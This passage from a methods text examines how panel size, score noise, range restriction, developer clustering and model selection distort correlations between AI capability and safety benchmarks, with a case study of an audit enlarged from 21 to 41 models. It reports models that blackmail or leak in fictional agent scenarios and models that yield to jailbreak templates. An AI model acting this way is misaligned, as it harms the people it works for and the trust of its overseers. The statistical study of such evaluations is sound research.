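Small panels also fail to detect relations that exist. The power of a study is the probability that it will find a statistically significant result when the true relation has a given size. By the usual standard, a result is significant if an equally strong one would occur less than 5% of the time with no true relation. The true correlation that a study has an 80% chance of detecting is approximately the one for which

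$$z = \frac{1.96+0.84}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

With 18 models this gives 0.62, the figure Wang and colleagues report. With seven models it gives 0.89, and with 41 it gives 0.43. Wang and colleagues estimate their power to detect a correlation of 0.4 at only about 0.35, so they would miss a real correlation of that size about two times in three.

Low power makes significant results misleading too. With 18 models, a correlation has to be about 0.47 or stronger to be significant. If the true correlation is 0.4, every significant positive estimate is too high.

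A weak or non-significant correlation from a small panel is poor evidence that two scores measure different things. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scored 12 models on hazardous knowledge, resistance to attempts to bypass their safeguards, and how usable their harmful answers were. The scores' correlations ranged from 0.33 to 0.56, and *FUSE* presents them as evidence that the scores measure different things, though not as a test of statistical independence. With 12 models, the approximate 95% confidence interval is −0.30 to 0.76 for the weakest correlation and −0.02 to 0.86 for the strongest. The scores could be nearly unrelated, or they could agree as closely as two ordinary capability tests do. There are good reasons to measure the three things separately, but these correlations add little support.

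Ren and colleagues compared safety benchmarks using 26 chat models, which allows firmer conclusions about strong correlations. Their correlation of 0.81 for TruthfulQA has an approximate interval of 0.62 to 0.91, well above zero. But the correlation of 0.33 for Discrim-Eval, which tests decisions about different groups of people, has an interval of −0.07 to 0.64. This estimate is below 0.40, their limit for a low correlation, but the true value could easily be above that limit.

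### Advice on panel size

Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024), in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, recommend comparing benchmarks on at least ten models, and preferably more, chosen at random from across the whole range of quality. They used results for more than 200 models on over 40 benchmarks. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

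They drew random sets of models and measured how much tau varied. In the smallest sets, its standard deviation approached 0.25. The agreement between Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench, two tests of answer quality, ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99, depending on how many models they compared. Following the advice about models reduced the average standard deviation across their tests from 0.31 to 0.20.

Ten models are enough to distinguish a very strong correlation from none, which is often all the designer of a new benchmark needs. Under the 80% formula, the smallest correlation that ten models can detect is 0.79. Sampling error shrinks as the true correlation approaches 1, and many of the benchmarks that Perlitz and colleagues compared measure related abilities and agree fairly well. Correlations between safety and capability are often closer to zero, where the error is largest. With ten models, the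 recommended minimum, unrelated scores also have a 14% chance of showing a correlation of 0.5 or stronger.

Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) followed the advice in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, which compares nine published tests of how persuasive AI models are. They used 15 models, which gives a standard error of about 0.27, and judged this sufficient to tell strong agreement from little or none. The average correlation among the eight tests with reliable scores was 0.25, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.50. The interval is wide for an average of 28 correlations because all 28 come from the same 15 models. Adding tests would not have narrowed it much without more models.

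*At what sample size do correlations stabilize?* (Schönbrodt and Perugini, 2013) concludes that in typical psychology studies, the sample should approach 250 people for a correlation to be stable. In one of its examples, a real online survey, the correlation between two questionnaire scales was 0.69 after 20 participants and 0.26 after 274.

Schönbrodt and Perugini got their figure from a simulation:

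1. They created an artificial population of a million cases with a known correlation.
2. They drew 100,000 samples of 1,000 cases each from it.
3. In each sample they computed the correlation for the first 20 cases, then for the first 21, and so on up to 1,000.
4. They recorded the point after which the correlation never again strayed more than a set distance from the true value.

With a permitted distance of 0.1, 80% of the samples had settled by 252 cases when the true correlation was 0.1, by 143 when it was 0.5 and by 65 when it was 0.7. With a permitted distance of 0.2, the same share had settled by 61, 34 and 20 cases, respectively.

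A misplaced parenthesis in the original code had switched off Fisher's transformation, as Schönbrodt (writing as nicebread) explains in *corEvol*, the online repository for the corrected code. With the transformation working, the 0.1 limit requires about 260 cases, whatever the true correlation. The published correction argues that plain correlation units are the better choice anyway, so the original numbers are still meaningful.

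The standard is strict because an estimate has to stay within the limit at every later sample size. A smaller panel can still show that a correlation is positive. Schönbrodt and Perugini note that 46 cases give an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.4. Their figures assume independent cases, which makes them optimistic for AI models. Even by these figures, Ren and colleagues' 26 chat models are far too few to fix a correlation to within 0.1, and the 53 models that Desai and colleagues tested are nearly enough only for strong correlations.

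### Noise in each model's score

So far the uncertainty has come from having too few models. A different kind comes from the scores themselves, because a model might have scored differently on other questions or in a second run. Adding models does not undo the weakening effect that such noise has on correlations. With noise in both scores, a and b, approximately

$$\rho_{\text{observed}} = \rho_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{r_a r_b}$$

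where r is a score's reliability, the share of its variation that reflects real differences between models.

Wang and colleagues estimated reliability by the split-half method. They divided a benchmark's items into two halves, scored every model on each half and correlated the two sets of scores. They did this for 50 random splits. Half a test is less reliable than a whole one, so they adjusted the result with the Spearman–Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r), where r is the correlation between the halves.

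| Score | Correlation between halves | Adjusted to full length |
|---|---|---|
| R-Judge specificity | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| InjecAgent | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| AgentHarm | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| MMLU | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks | 0.54 | 0.70 |

The choice of questions therefore cannot explain the fall in the correlation between R-Judge specificity and MMLU. With reliabilities of 0.99 and 0.96, noise from that choice would reduce a true correlation of 0.85 only to about 0.83. The last row shows less agreement, but it compares two scenarios, one about blackmail and one about leaks, and models may really behave differently in them.

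Even when reliability is high, the top of a ranking can change. When Wang and colleagues resampled AgentHarm's 44 tasks, a model in the safest quarter of the panel stayed there 79% of the time.

### Repeated runs and reworded tasks

Split-half reliability comes from a single run, so it doesn't measure how much scores would vary between runs. Wang and colleagues ran each benchmark once per model and say their intervals leave out this variation.

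Variation between runs can be large for agents. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 complete runs of one setup on LiveMCPBench, a set of 95 tasks for agents that use software tools. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points. The spread came partly from the agent, which took different steps each time, and partly from the judge model, which wrote new marking criteria for every run.

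Safety scores can vary even more. In *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026), a safe model's score from a single run differed from its ten-run average by an average of 8.3 points on a scale of 0 to 100. With nine runs, the gap fell to 0.9 points, but this understates the error because the ten-run average includes those nine runs. Independent runs with a standard deviation of 11 points would produce gaps of about these sizes, and the ten-run average would then have a standard error of about 3.5 points.

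Some of the noise cancels out when results are combined into an overall score. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) had a judge model mark the same answers twice on Arena-Hard, a test of general helpfulness. The judge changed its verdict on 21.2% of the prompts, but the overall score moved by only about a point. Noise that matters when studying individual answers may therefore hardly affect a ranking of models.

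Dementaviciute and colleagues measured both kinds of reliability for their persuasion tests. For the eight reliable tests, split-half reliability ranged from 0.82 to 0.99, and the correlation between two runs ranged from 0.64 to 0.99. The second range starts lower partly because they repeated only a fifth of the items. They calculated that, even with this noise, any two of these tests could correlate at 0.86 or more, so noise could not explain an average correlation of 0.25.

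Repeating a test with the same wording doesn't show whether the wording affects the result. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) measured the variation from repetition and from wording separately. They offered models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a certain payment of between 5 and 15, asked each question 50 times, and estimated the payment at which the model switched from the gamble to the certain amount. For Claude Opus 5, the switching point had a standard deviation of 0.31 tokens across repeated runs. Rewording the question without changing its content moved the point by up to 0.86 tokens, even with the most extreme fifth of the results excluded. Showing the payments all together rather than one at a time changed it by 1.46 tokens.

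Rewording had little effect on Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6, and their standard deviations over repeated runs were all below 0.04. Noise can differ greatly between models in the same panel, so a margin of error measured on one model may be wrong for another.

Desai and colleagues compared their model rankings with those of HELM, an older benchmarking project. The average correlation was 0.74 on ten benchmarks but only 0.25 on the four they later dropped for formatting problems, probably because HELM's prompts included solved examples and theirs did not. However, the two projects had only three models in common on these benchmarks. With three models and no ties, a rank correlation can only be −1, −0.5, 0.5 or 1, so an average of 0.25 over four benchmarks is weak evidence by itself.

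*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) ranked 13 models under different combinations of harm benchmark and scoring method. The ranks of the seven models in the middle had standard deviations of 1.3 to 2.6 places, while those of the obvious outliers varied less. Repeated tests are therefore more useful for choosing between two middling models than for avoiding the worst one.

A researcher with a limited budget usually gains more from testing more models than from retesting the same ones, unless the only models left to add are close relatives of those already tested. Suppose that models' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and that one run adds noise with a standard deviation of 5.4, as on LiveMCPBench. The reliability of a single run is then 10²/(10² + 5.4²), or 0.77. If the capability score has no noise, a true correlation of 0.5 will show up as about 0.44 on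 average. Averaging five runs per model raises this to 0.49, at five times the cost. Testing 40 models instead of 20 only doubles the cost, and it reduces the standard error of the correlation from 0.23 to 0.16 when the true correlation is zero.

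## How the choice of models changes the correlation

Adding models to a panel reduces sampling error, but it does not correct the error from choosing models that are wrong for the question. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) reports an example from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. Two of the leaderboard's six tests are MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MuSR, which requires reasoning about long stories. The correlation between the two scores is about 0.5 across all 4,576 models, but −0.64 across a subset of 188.

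On the full leaderboard, all 15 pairs of tests correlate positively. In the subset of 188 models, mathematics and story reasoning correlate negatively, and sampling error cannot explain this, because the 95% interval runs from −0.71 to −0.54. The subset contains every model with public scores for the separate parts of each test, so it overrepresents well-known models. A researcher who had only this subset would confidently conclude that models gain in mathematics at the expense of story reasoning.

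Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal largely to the mix of model sizes, but size seems to explain only a little of it. When they hold size constant, the correlation is still 0.32 on the full leaderboard and −0.63 in the subset. If size were the main reason, the two correlations should be much closer. Something else about how models got into the subset must matter, and Sha and Zhao also mention selection and training style as possible reasons.

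Some correlations change much less with the choice of models. The correlation between BBH and MMLU-Pro, which test reasoning and knowledge, stayed between 0.88 and 0.97 in all seven groups of models that Sha and Zhao tried. Few safety scores correlate with capability that strongly.

### Range restriction

Suppose that safety rises steadily with capability, but that equally capable models differ in safety for other reasons. When the tested models vary widely in capability, the safety differences due to capability are large compared with those due to other causes. When the models are close in capability, the differences due to capability shrink while the others stay the same size, so the correlation is lower. Statisticians call this range restriction.

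The size of the drop follows from a short calculation. Measure both scores in units of their standard deviation in the wide panel, and let r be their correlation there. Capability then accounts for r² of the variance in safety, and everything else accounts for 1 − r². Now take a panel in which the standard deviation of capability is only u times as large. Capability contributes r²u² to the variance in safety, while the rest still contributes 1 − r². The new correlation is the square root of capability's share of the total, with the same sign as r:

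$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}$$

If r is 0.7 and the narrow panel has half the spread, r′ = 0.35/√(0.51 + 0.1225) ≈ 0.44. The table gives other cases, including a panel with twice the spread.

| Original correlation | Twice the spread | Three-quarters | Half | A quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 0.7 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.46 |

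Psychologists usually apply the formula in reverse. For example, a medical school can measure later success only among the students it admitted, and the correlation between entrance test scores and success is lower among them than it would be among all applicants. *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* (Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues, 2016) gives Thorndike's standard correction, which estimates the correlation for all applicants. It assumes a straight-line relation and the same amount of unexplained variation at every test score. The formula is for Pearson correlations, so it applies only approximately to Spearman's.

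The agent-safety audit by Wang and colleagues provides a rough check of the formula. Across their 18 models, balanced accuracy on R-Judge correlates at about 0.57 with published GPQA scores. GPQA scores among the top nine models on that benchmark have 71% of the full panel's spread, so the formula predicts a correlation of 0.44 for them, and the observed correlation is 0.53. For the bottom nine, the formula predicts 0.34, and the observed correlation is 0.40. The correlation is lower in both halves than in the full panel, although sampling error in groups of nine could easily produce such a drop.

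A panel of today's leading models would cover a much narrower range of capability. In the Vals AI ranking from September 2026, the top 26 models were all within about five points of one another on GPQA, while the standard deviation in Wang and colleagues' larger panel was 18 points. If each GPQA point represented the same difference in capability, a correlation of 0.7 would shrink to 0.14 or less. The actual drop is probably smaller, because scores bunch together near the ceiling. Still, a study of leading models could easily find almost no relation between capability and safety, even if the relation is strong across models in general.

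Perlitz and colleagues found the same effect in capability and preference benchmarks, which agreed less about models with neighbouring ranks than about models drawn at random from the whole range. The difference was larger when fewer models were compared. Agreement also fell as they narrowed the comparison to the top models. They note that benchmarks almost never agree on the top three.

Range restriction may not be the only reason the scores correlate less among the strongest models. Sha and Zhao estimated that the leaderboard's six scores effectively contain 1.6 independent dimensions for upper-middle models but 2.7 for the strongest. They suggest that developers train the strongest models in more varied ways, some concentrating on reasoning and others on knowledge or following instructions.

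Mixing small and large models raises the correlation. If the correlation among large models is 0.3, adding enough small ones to double the spread in capability raises it to 0.53, even if capability relates to safety among the large models exactly as before. The models that Ren and colleagues used in 2024 ranged from a very small Qwen model to Mixtral 8x22B, so the resulting correlations may overstate how well capability predicts safety among models that a company would seriously consider.

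Both kinds of panel can be valid. Sha and Zhao advise people choosing between models of similar size to look at the correlation within that size band, and people deciding whether to move to a much larger model to look at the correlation across sizes. In their 188-model subset, the correlation between MATH and MuSR was −0.68 for models with 14 to 35 billion parameters and −0.30 for larger ones.

The formula can shrink or enlarge a correlation but cannot change its sign, so range restriction alone does not explain a reversal, though a curved relation can. On AgentHarm, a very weak model may look safe because it cannot finish a harmful task, and a strong one may look safe because its developer trained it well to refuse. If models in between can do the tasks and often agree to, the correlation between capability and safety will be negative in the lower half of the capability range and positive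 in the upper half. The correlation for the whole panel then depends on how many models come from each half.

### Release date as a shared cause

Scores that are otherwise unrelated can correlate when the models' release dates span a long period. Developers improve their models' knowledge and reasoning from year to year and also revise the safety training. Later models may also have learned to resist attacks published before they were trained. One of Wang and colleagues' jailbreak tests uses three prompt templates from 2023. Half of the 22 models from 2024 and 2025 refused every request under one of these templates, possibly because developers already knew about it.

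If two scores are related only through release date, and both relations are linear, their correlation is the product of their correlations with release date. For example, if release date has a correlation of 0.8 with capability and 0.7 with safety, capability and safety have a correlation of 0.56, even though the more capable of two models released on the same day is no more likely to be the safer one. If the release dates of the tested models are only a quarter as spread out, the range restriction formula reduces the correlations with date to 0.32 and 0.24, and the correlation between capability and safety falls to 0.08.

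Epoch AI warns that the effect is strongest when a panel has a few models released over many years. Five models released a year apart will probably rank in nearly the same order on any two tests on which scores have improved over time.

Models of the same period also resemble each other in ways that a single capability score does not capture. Sha and Zhao compared 134 agents by which of the 500 software bug-fixing tasks in SWE-bench Verified each one solved. Overall ability accounted for about half of the variation. The next largest difference between agents accounted for only 7%, but it separated pre-2025 agents from later ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.97.

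Desai and colleagues split their 53 models by release date, with 27 released before October 2024 and 26 after, and repeated their analysis on each group. They report that their main findings held in both. This makes it unlikely that differences between old and new models produced the findings, though each group still covers a range of dates.

### Models from the same developer

Models from one developer often share training data, methods and refusal policies, and their judgments can be similar. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), AI models and human experts judged the prospects of 30 new ventures. The judgments of most GPT-5 variants correlated with one another at 0.80 to 0.97, but those of the smallest variant, GPT-5-Nano, correlated with the others at 0.44 to 0.65.

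*Libra-Leaderboard* (2024) reports that models of the same family also tend to cluster together across safety tasks. In *SAGE* (2025), the Llama 2 models were the safest, the Mistral and Phi-3 models were significantly less safe, and safety showed no apparent trend with model size. The Llama 2 models also had high refusal rates, so caution may explain part of the difference.

This resemblance developer by developer, or developer clustering, reduces how much a panel can tell us. Suppose that it has m models from each developer, and that two models from the same developer have a correlation of c on capability and s on safety. If capability and safety are otherwise unrelated, the panel is worth about as much as an independent one with this many models:

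$$n_{\text{effective}} \approx \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\,cs}$$

For 20 models, four from each of five developers, with c and s both 0.7, the denominator is 1 + 3 × 0.49, or 2.47. The 20 models therefore give about as much information as eight independent ones, and the standard error of the correlation is about 0.36 instead of the 0.23 expected from 20 independent models.

Clustering can also hide the correlation within each developer's range of models. Wang and colleagues looked at this in an enlarged panel of 41 models from 12 developers, six of which had at least four models each. One of their two safety scores measures whether a model avoids blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and the other measures whether it resists harmful requests under the jailbreak templates. The table gives each score's correlation with capability.

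| Developer | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks | Number of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.71 | 0.67 | 5 |
| OpenAI | 0.59 | 0.64 | 8 |
| Meta | −0.40 | −0.40 | 4 |
| Google | −0.60 | −0.40 | 4 |
| Qwen | −0.90 | 0.80 | 5 |
| Mistral | −1.00 | −0.40 | 4 |
| Weighted mean | −0.14 | 0.26 | |

There are far too few models here to show that Anthropic's models become safer as they become more capable or that Mistral's become more dangerous. Four models can be ranked in only 24 orders, and two of those give a perfect correlation, positive or negative, so chance alone produces one about 8% of the time. Three-quarters of the orders give a correlation of at least 0.4 in either direction. Even for OpenAI's eight models, the approximate 95% interval for the correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks runs from −0.20 to 0.91.

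Some developers also have a narrow range of scores. For example, Anthropic's models score close to the maximum, so their ranking may depend on very small differences. Taken together, the six correlations for blackmail and leaks are somewhat more extreme than chance would usually produce. Developers may therefore really differ, but the data do not show which ones do or why.

The weighted means suggest no strong tendency common to all six developers, but they are imprecise. If capability and safety were unrelated within every developer, each mean would have a standard error of about 0.2, so both means are consistent with either no correlation or a modest one.

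There is better evidence that developers differ in safety at a given level of capability. Wang and colleagues removed the part of each model's safety rank that capability predicts, then measured how much of the remaining variation lay between the seven developers with at least three models each. The effect size, which runs up to 1 and corrects for the number of developers, was 0.34 for avoiding blackmail and leaks and 0.57 for resisting jailbreaks. Among three models with similar capability scores, the share of decisions that avoided blackmail and leaks was 0.99 for o3-mini, 0.70 for Grok 4.3 and 0.19 for DeepSeek-V3.

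These differences may come from the developers' safety work, but they could also reflect differences in agentic skill, which MMLU and GPQA do not measure, or in the models' age and size. Whatever the cause, the correlation for a mixed panel depends on which developers are in it. Adding a developer whose models are capable but unsafe will lower the correlation, even if the other developers' results stay the same.

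### Leaving out and resampling developers

Researchers can check whether a correlation depends on one developer's models by removing each developer's models in turn and recomputing it. Wang and colleagues did this for every pair of the three benchmarks with broad coverage.

| Pair of safety scores | All developers | Range with one developer left out |
|---|---|---|
| R-Judge specificity and InjecAgent | 0.30 | 0.03 to 0.48 |
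| R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm | 0.02 | −0.22 to 0.39 |
| InjecAgent and AgentHarm | −0.33 | −0.51 to −0.23 |

The correlation between R-Judge and AgentHarm is near zero because Meta's and OpenAI's models shift it in opposite directions. In the published scores, it rises to 0.39 without Meta's three models and falls to −0.22 without OpenAI's six. Two of the Meta models, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, lower the correlation because they label nearly every R-Judge record unsafe but are among the safest models on AgentHarm.

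Correlations with capability can be equally sensitive to which developers are included. When Wang and colleagues removed one developer at a time, the correlation between R-Judge specificity and GPQA ranged from −0.24 to 0.21. The correlation between F1 and GPQA stayed between 0.55 and 0.78, so no single developer is responsible for it.

If the correlation stays within a narrow range when each developer's models are removed in turn, that is only limited evidence that it doesn't depend on the choice of models. The recalculations share most of their models, so the range is not a confidence interval. Removing one developer at a time also misses cases in which two developers produce a result together, because the other developer's models are still included. The range also doesn't show how the correlation would change if developers outside the panel were added.

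Resampling by developer estimates uncertainty more directly. The researcher randomly draws as many developers as the original panel has, with replacement, and includes all of a developer's models each time that developer is drawn. Some developers are therefore counted more than once, and others are left out. The researcher calculates the correlation for this new sample and repeats the process many times. The middle 95% of the resulting correlations form a bootstrap interval.

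Wang and colleagues applied this to their strongest link between safety scores, the one between AgentHarm and jailbreak resistance. After adjustment for capability, the correlation was 0.72 across 19 models from eight developers. Treating the models as independent gives an approximate interval of 0.4 to 0.9. Resampling by developer gave 0.17 to 0.97, so the link is probably real but could be weak. They treat the second interval as descriptive, which is sensible because eight developers are few for this method.

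Desai and colleagues grouped their 53 models into 31 families and resampled by family. Using families rather than developers gives more groups, which makes the method more reliable. But two families from one company may still share data and safety policies, in which case the intervals are somewhat too narrow.

### Models that never enter the panel

Researchers exclude some models before computing a correlation. Wang and colleagues excluded Qwen3-32B from R-Judge because 21% of its output did not contain a usable verdict. GPT-5, a much more capable model, failed the same check, with valid verdicts on only 20.1% of records. Kimi K2.6 and two Nemotron 3 models were excluded from the enlarged panel because they returned too few usable answers on the capability tests or reasoned without stopping. Such failures often come from the test software (the harness) or the service that hosts the model,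 and can affect models at any level of capability.

Keeping a model that cannot handle a test's format, instead of dropping it, can still leave it with the wrong rank. Desai and colleagues describe a reasoning test, bAbI, that tells models to answer with a single word. On 52 of the 1,000 questions, the correct answer is a route with two steps, such as "west north", so a model that follows the instruction gets no credit. Of their 53 models, 47 scored zero on all 52 questions.

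Missing published scores also limit which models a study can include. Sha and Zhao's subset of 188 models includes only those with detailed public results, and studies that use developers' own MMLU scores exclude every model whose developer did not report one. Epoch AI notes that this kind of selection also affects its correlations between benchmarks.

Excluding some cases can create a correlation between two unrelated measures. Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe (2017), in *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*, simulated 1,000 university applicants whose test scores and school grades were unrelated (the correlation was 0.01). The university admitted the 20% with the highest sum of the two. Among those admitted, the correlation was −0.71, because anyone with a low test score needed a high grade to get in, and vice versa.

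The same could happen with AI models. Suppose that companies mostly host models that are either very capable or very safe, and that researchers test only hosted models. Models that are poor on both counts would mostly be missing from the sample, so there would appear to be a trade-off between capability and safety. Selection by overall quality may also have contributed to the negative correlation between MATH and MuSR in the 188-model subset, although Sha and Zhao did not test this.

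Leaving out part of a group can also weaken a correlation. In Zimmermann and colleagues' simulation, test scores had a correlation of 0.57 with later success among all applicants but only 0.37 among those admitted. A harness that weak models cannot operate has a similar effect because it excludes the least capable models.

How well a researcher can correct for missing scores depends on why they are missing. Pfaffel and colleagues distinguish three cases. If models drop out by chance, the remaining ones are representative. If dropping out depends only on something the researcher has measured, such as capability, the available scores can help estimate the missing ones. If it depends on the missing safety score itself, for example because the most cautious models refuse to take the test, the researcher cannot tell how large the bias is from the available data without further assumptions.

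Two models with jailbreak results, Command R and Qwen 2.5 7B, had no usable AgentHarm score. To see how much the missing scores could matter, Wang and colleagues tried every pair of possible scores for the two models, in steps of 0.01. The correlation, originally 0.72, ranged from 0.46 to 0.78. If both models had scored 0.90, the interval from resampling developers would have been −0.22 to 0.90, which includes zero. A score that high is plausible because AgentHarm counts a failed attempt as safe.

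### Choosing a panel

The kind of model matters as well as the number. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* tested 13 open models: four ordinary assistants, three models deliberately modified to remove their refusals, and six trained further for purposes such as finance or medicine. Gemma 2 was among the three safest under every combination of prompts and scoring rules used to rank the models, and two of the models with refusals removed were always among the four least safe.

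Among the less stable models in the middle, those with specialised training changed rank most. A finance model from WiroAI moved across nine positions, and the medical model Meditron3 and another finance model moved across six each. Models in the middle are less stable partly because a model at either end of a ranking can move in only one direction. Because the ends are more stable, a researcher can make safety benchmarks appear to agree by adding a few models without refusals, which nearly every test will place last. Such models may also weaken the correlation between capability and safety scores if they keep most of their capability but become much less safe.

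Researchers should therefore first define the population they want their panel to represent, such as all models released in the past year that a company could use for customer service, and say whether it includes modified and specialised models. They should then select models at random, as Perlitz and colleagues recommend, and make sure the selection covers different sizes, architectures and training methods. Where that is impractical, they can at least fix the list before they see any safety scores, then report every model that dropped out and why.

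The panel's spread of capability should also match the population's, and readers need to know how wide it is. Perlitz and colleagues advise reporting agreement at several levels, for example across the whole panel and within groups of 5, 10 and 20 models with adjacent ranks. Doing this for a capability correlation would show whether it still holds among models that someone might realistically choose between.

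Finally, the sample should include several models from each of many developers, although a limited budget forces a trade-off between the number of developers and the number of models from each. If models from the same developer resemble each other as much as in the earlier example, 40 models from ten developers provide about as much information as 16 independent models, and 40 from 20 developers provide about as much as 27. Testing one model from each of 40 developers would be best for estimating the overall correlation, but it would reveal nothing about the correlation among a single developer's models. Four models per developer are barely enough to estimate that correlation even when researchers average over many developers, and too few to estimate it for any one developer.

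## What happened when newer models were added

In July 2026, Wang and colleagues enlarged the panel for their agent-safety audit from 21 models with capability scores to 41, and from nine developers to 12. On the original panel, more capable models tended to do worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks, with a capability correlation of −0.44. On the larger panel, that correlation rose to −0.16. The capability correlation for resisting jailbreaks also rose, from 0.08 to 0.34.

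Both safety tests run through an ordinary chat interface, so they were easier than AgentHarm to repeat on new models. The score for avoiding blackmail and leaks, which Wang and colleagues call misalignment safety, is based on 100 decisions per model. For the jailbreak score, a judge model rates the responses to 50 forbidden requests under each of the three templates.

### Two batches of new models

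Newer models were first added to test a different correlation. Models that were good at recognising harmless behaviour on R-Judge had also seemed somewhat better at avoiding blackmail and leaks. Across the 18 models with results on all the main benchmarks, the correlation was 0.41 after adjustment for capability. A note dated 7 July described a plan to test eight more models, and to stop running R-Judge on further models if the correlation fell below 0.30.

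Only five of the eight newer models could be included in the correlation. Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped after 228 of the 571 records, GLM-4.5 had no GPQA score, and GPT-5 gave too few usable verdicts. With the five added, the correlation was 0.23 across 25 models, and Wang and colleagues stopped running R-Judge.

The stop rule saved effort, but a correlation of 0.23 is weak evidence that the relation was a fluke. That correlation is across 25 models, five new and 20 original. The correlation was 0.37 on the same 20 original models, so adding the new ones lowered it from 0.37 to 0.23. That drop is only about 1.3 standard errors by the formula for nested panels.

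Six of the eight models, including GPT-5, had scores on both anchors, so they could be included in the comparison with capability. Among these six, the more capable models were better at avoiding blackmail and leaks, the opposite of the original pattern. After seeing this, Wang and colleagues wrote a second note, dated 9 July. It named 17 more candidates and allowed models to be excluded only on technical grounds, such as too few usable answers, so that nobody could drop a model because of its safety score. Fourteen of the 17 met these rules. One of them, MiniMax-M3, gave too many cut-off answers in the blackmail and leak scenarios, so that analysis has 40 models and the jailbreak analysis has 41.

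The second note also predicted that the correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail and leaks would lie between −0.20 and 0.25 on the whole enlarged panel, with an interval that excluded −0.44. The prediction would fail if the correlation was −0.35 or lower and statistically significant. The result was −0.16, with an interval from −0.54 to 0.22. The estimate was in the predicted range, but the interval did not exclude −0.44.

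The first half of the prediction was fairly easy to get right, because 27 of the 40 models had already been tested when the note was written. The second half was harder than it looks, because with 40 models, even the relatively narrow interval from Fisher's transformation includes −0.44 unless the estimate is above about −0.15. An estimate near the bottom of the predicted range therefore could not have satisfied both halves.

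The table shows the correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail and leaks in each batch. Capability is standardised over the whole enlarged panel, and the intervals use Fisher's transformation.

| Models | Number | Capability correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original panel | 21 | −0.45 | −0.74 to −0.03 |
| First batch | 6 | 0.54 | −0.48 to 0.94 |
| Second batch | 13 | 0.01 | −0.55 to 0.56 |
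| Both new batches | 19 | 0.07 | −0.40 to 0.51 |
| All models | 40 | −0.16 | −0.45 to 0.16 |

Wang and colleagues got wider intervals by resampling the models. Their interval for the original panel runs from −0.85 to 0.09, so even the correlation that prompted the follow-up was not clearly different from zero.

### Testing the change itself

For jailbreaks, the interval on the enlarged panel runs from 0.03 to 0.60, which excludes zero. An approximate interval for the original 21 models runs from −0.36 to 0.49, which includes it. This contrast doesn't establish that a relation between capability and jailbreak resistance has appeared, because the two estimates could still differ only by chance. Testing for a change requires the uncertainty of the difference between the estimates.

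Wang and colleagues estimated this with a nested bootstrap, which works roughly as follows:

1. Draw 21 models at random from the original panel, with replacement.
2. Draw as many models as were added from the new ones, also with replacement.
3. Compute the capability correlation for the first draw alone, then for both draws together.
4. Subtract the first correlation from the second.
5. Repeat many times and take the middle 95% of the differences.

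The redrawn original models count in both correlations, which takes account of the overlap between the panels.

The correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks rose by 0.27 (interval −0.25 to 0.78), and the correlation with resisting jailbreaks rose by 0.26 (interval −0.14 to 0.69). Both intervals include zero but also extend above 0.6, so the data don't show whether the underlying relations changed. The formula for nested panels gives a similar result, with changes of about 1.8 standard errors for blackmail and leaks and 1.6 for jailbreaks.

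The difference is larger when the new models are compared with the old ones instead of pooled with them. The correlation between general capability and avoiding blackmail and leaks is 0.07 among the new models and −0.45 among the old ones. But each group is small, so the uncertainty is also larger, and the difference is again about 1.6 standard errors.

Adding more new models would have helped only to a limited extent, because the old correlation would still be estimated from only 21 models. If the true correlation were −0.44 in the old population of models and 0.07 in the new one, a study with 21 old models would have at most a 63% chance of detecting the change, however many new models it tested.

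### Chance, developers or model generation

Given those intervals, chance alone could explain both changes. It probably explains at least part of the change for blackmail and leaks, because the −0.44 was one of the more striking results on the original panel, and striking results from small panels tend to shrink when researchers add models.

The mix of developers is a less likely explanation. Wang and colleagues drew sets of 21 models from the enlarged panel, each with the same number of models per developer as the original panel. If the new developers had caused the change, the correlation in these sets should have returned to about −0.44. The median correlation was −0.17, and half of the sets had correlations between −0.27 and −0.08. This rules out the number of models from each developer as the sole cause, but not a change in which of a developer's models are in the panel, such as more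 small ones or more reasoning models.

The remaining possible explanation is model generation. The blackmail and leak scenarios come from research published in 2025, so developers of later models could have trained against them, and descriptions of the scenarios could have entered the training data. If the most capable new models benefited most from this, the old negative correlation would weaken. This is plausible, but Wang and colleagues say their data do not establish it. The two batches also separate generations imperfectly, because GPT-5 counts as a new model but came out in August 2025, and the original panel includes other models from that year.

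A pooled correlation can also rise when the correlation within each generation stays the same. For example, capability and safety could be unrelated within each of two equally large groups of models, while the newer group averages 1.4 standard deviations higher on both. The correlation across all the models would then be about 0.33, close to the 0.34 for jailbreaks.

### A contrast that held on the original panel

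The gap between two correlations in the original panel was much more stable. Across 20 models, capability correlated at 0.60 with success on 40 customer-service tasks and at −0.41 with avoiding blackmail and leaks, a gap of 1.00 with an interval from 0.49 to 1.48. The gap stayed between 0.90 and 1.16 when Wang and colleagues left out one model or one developer at a time, and it was at least 0.5 in 97% of random subsets of ten models.

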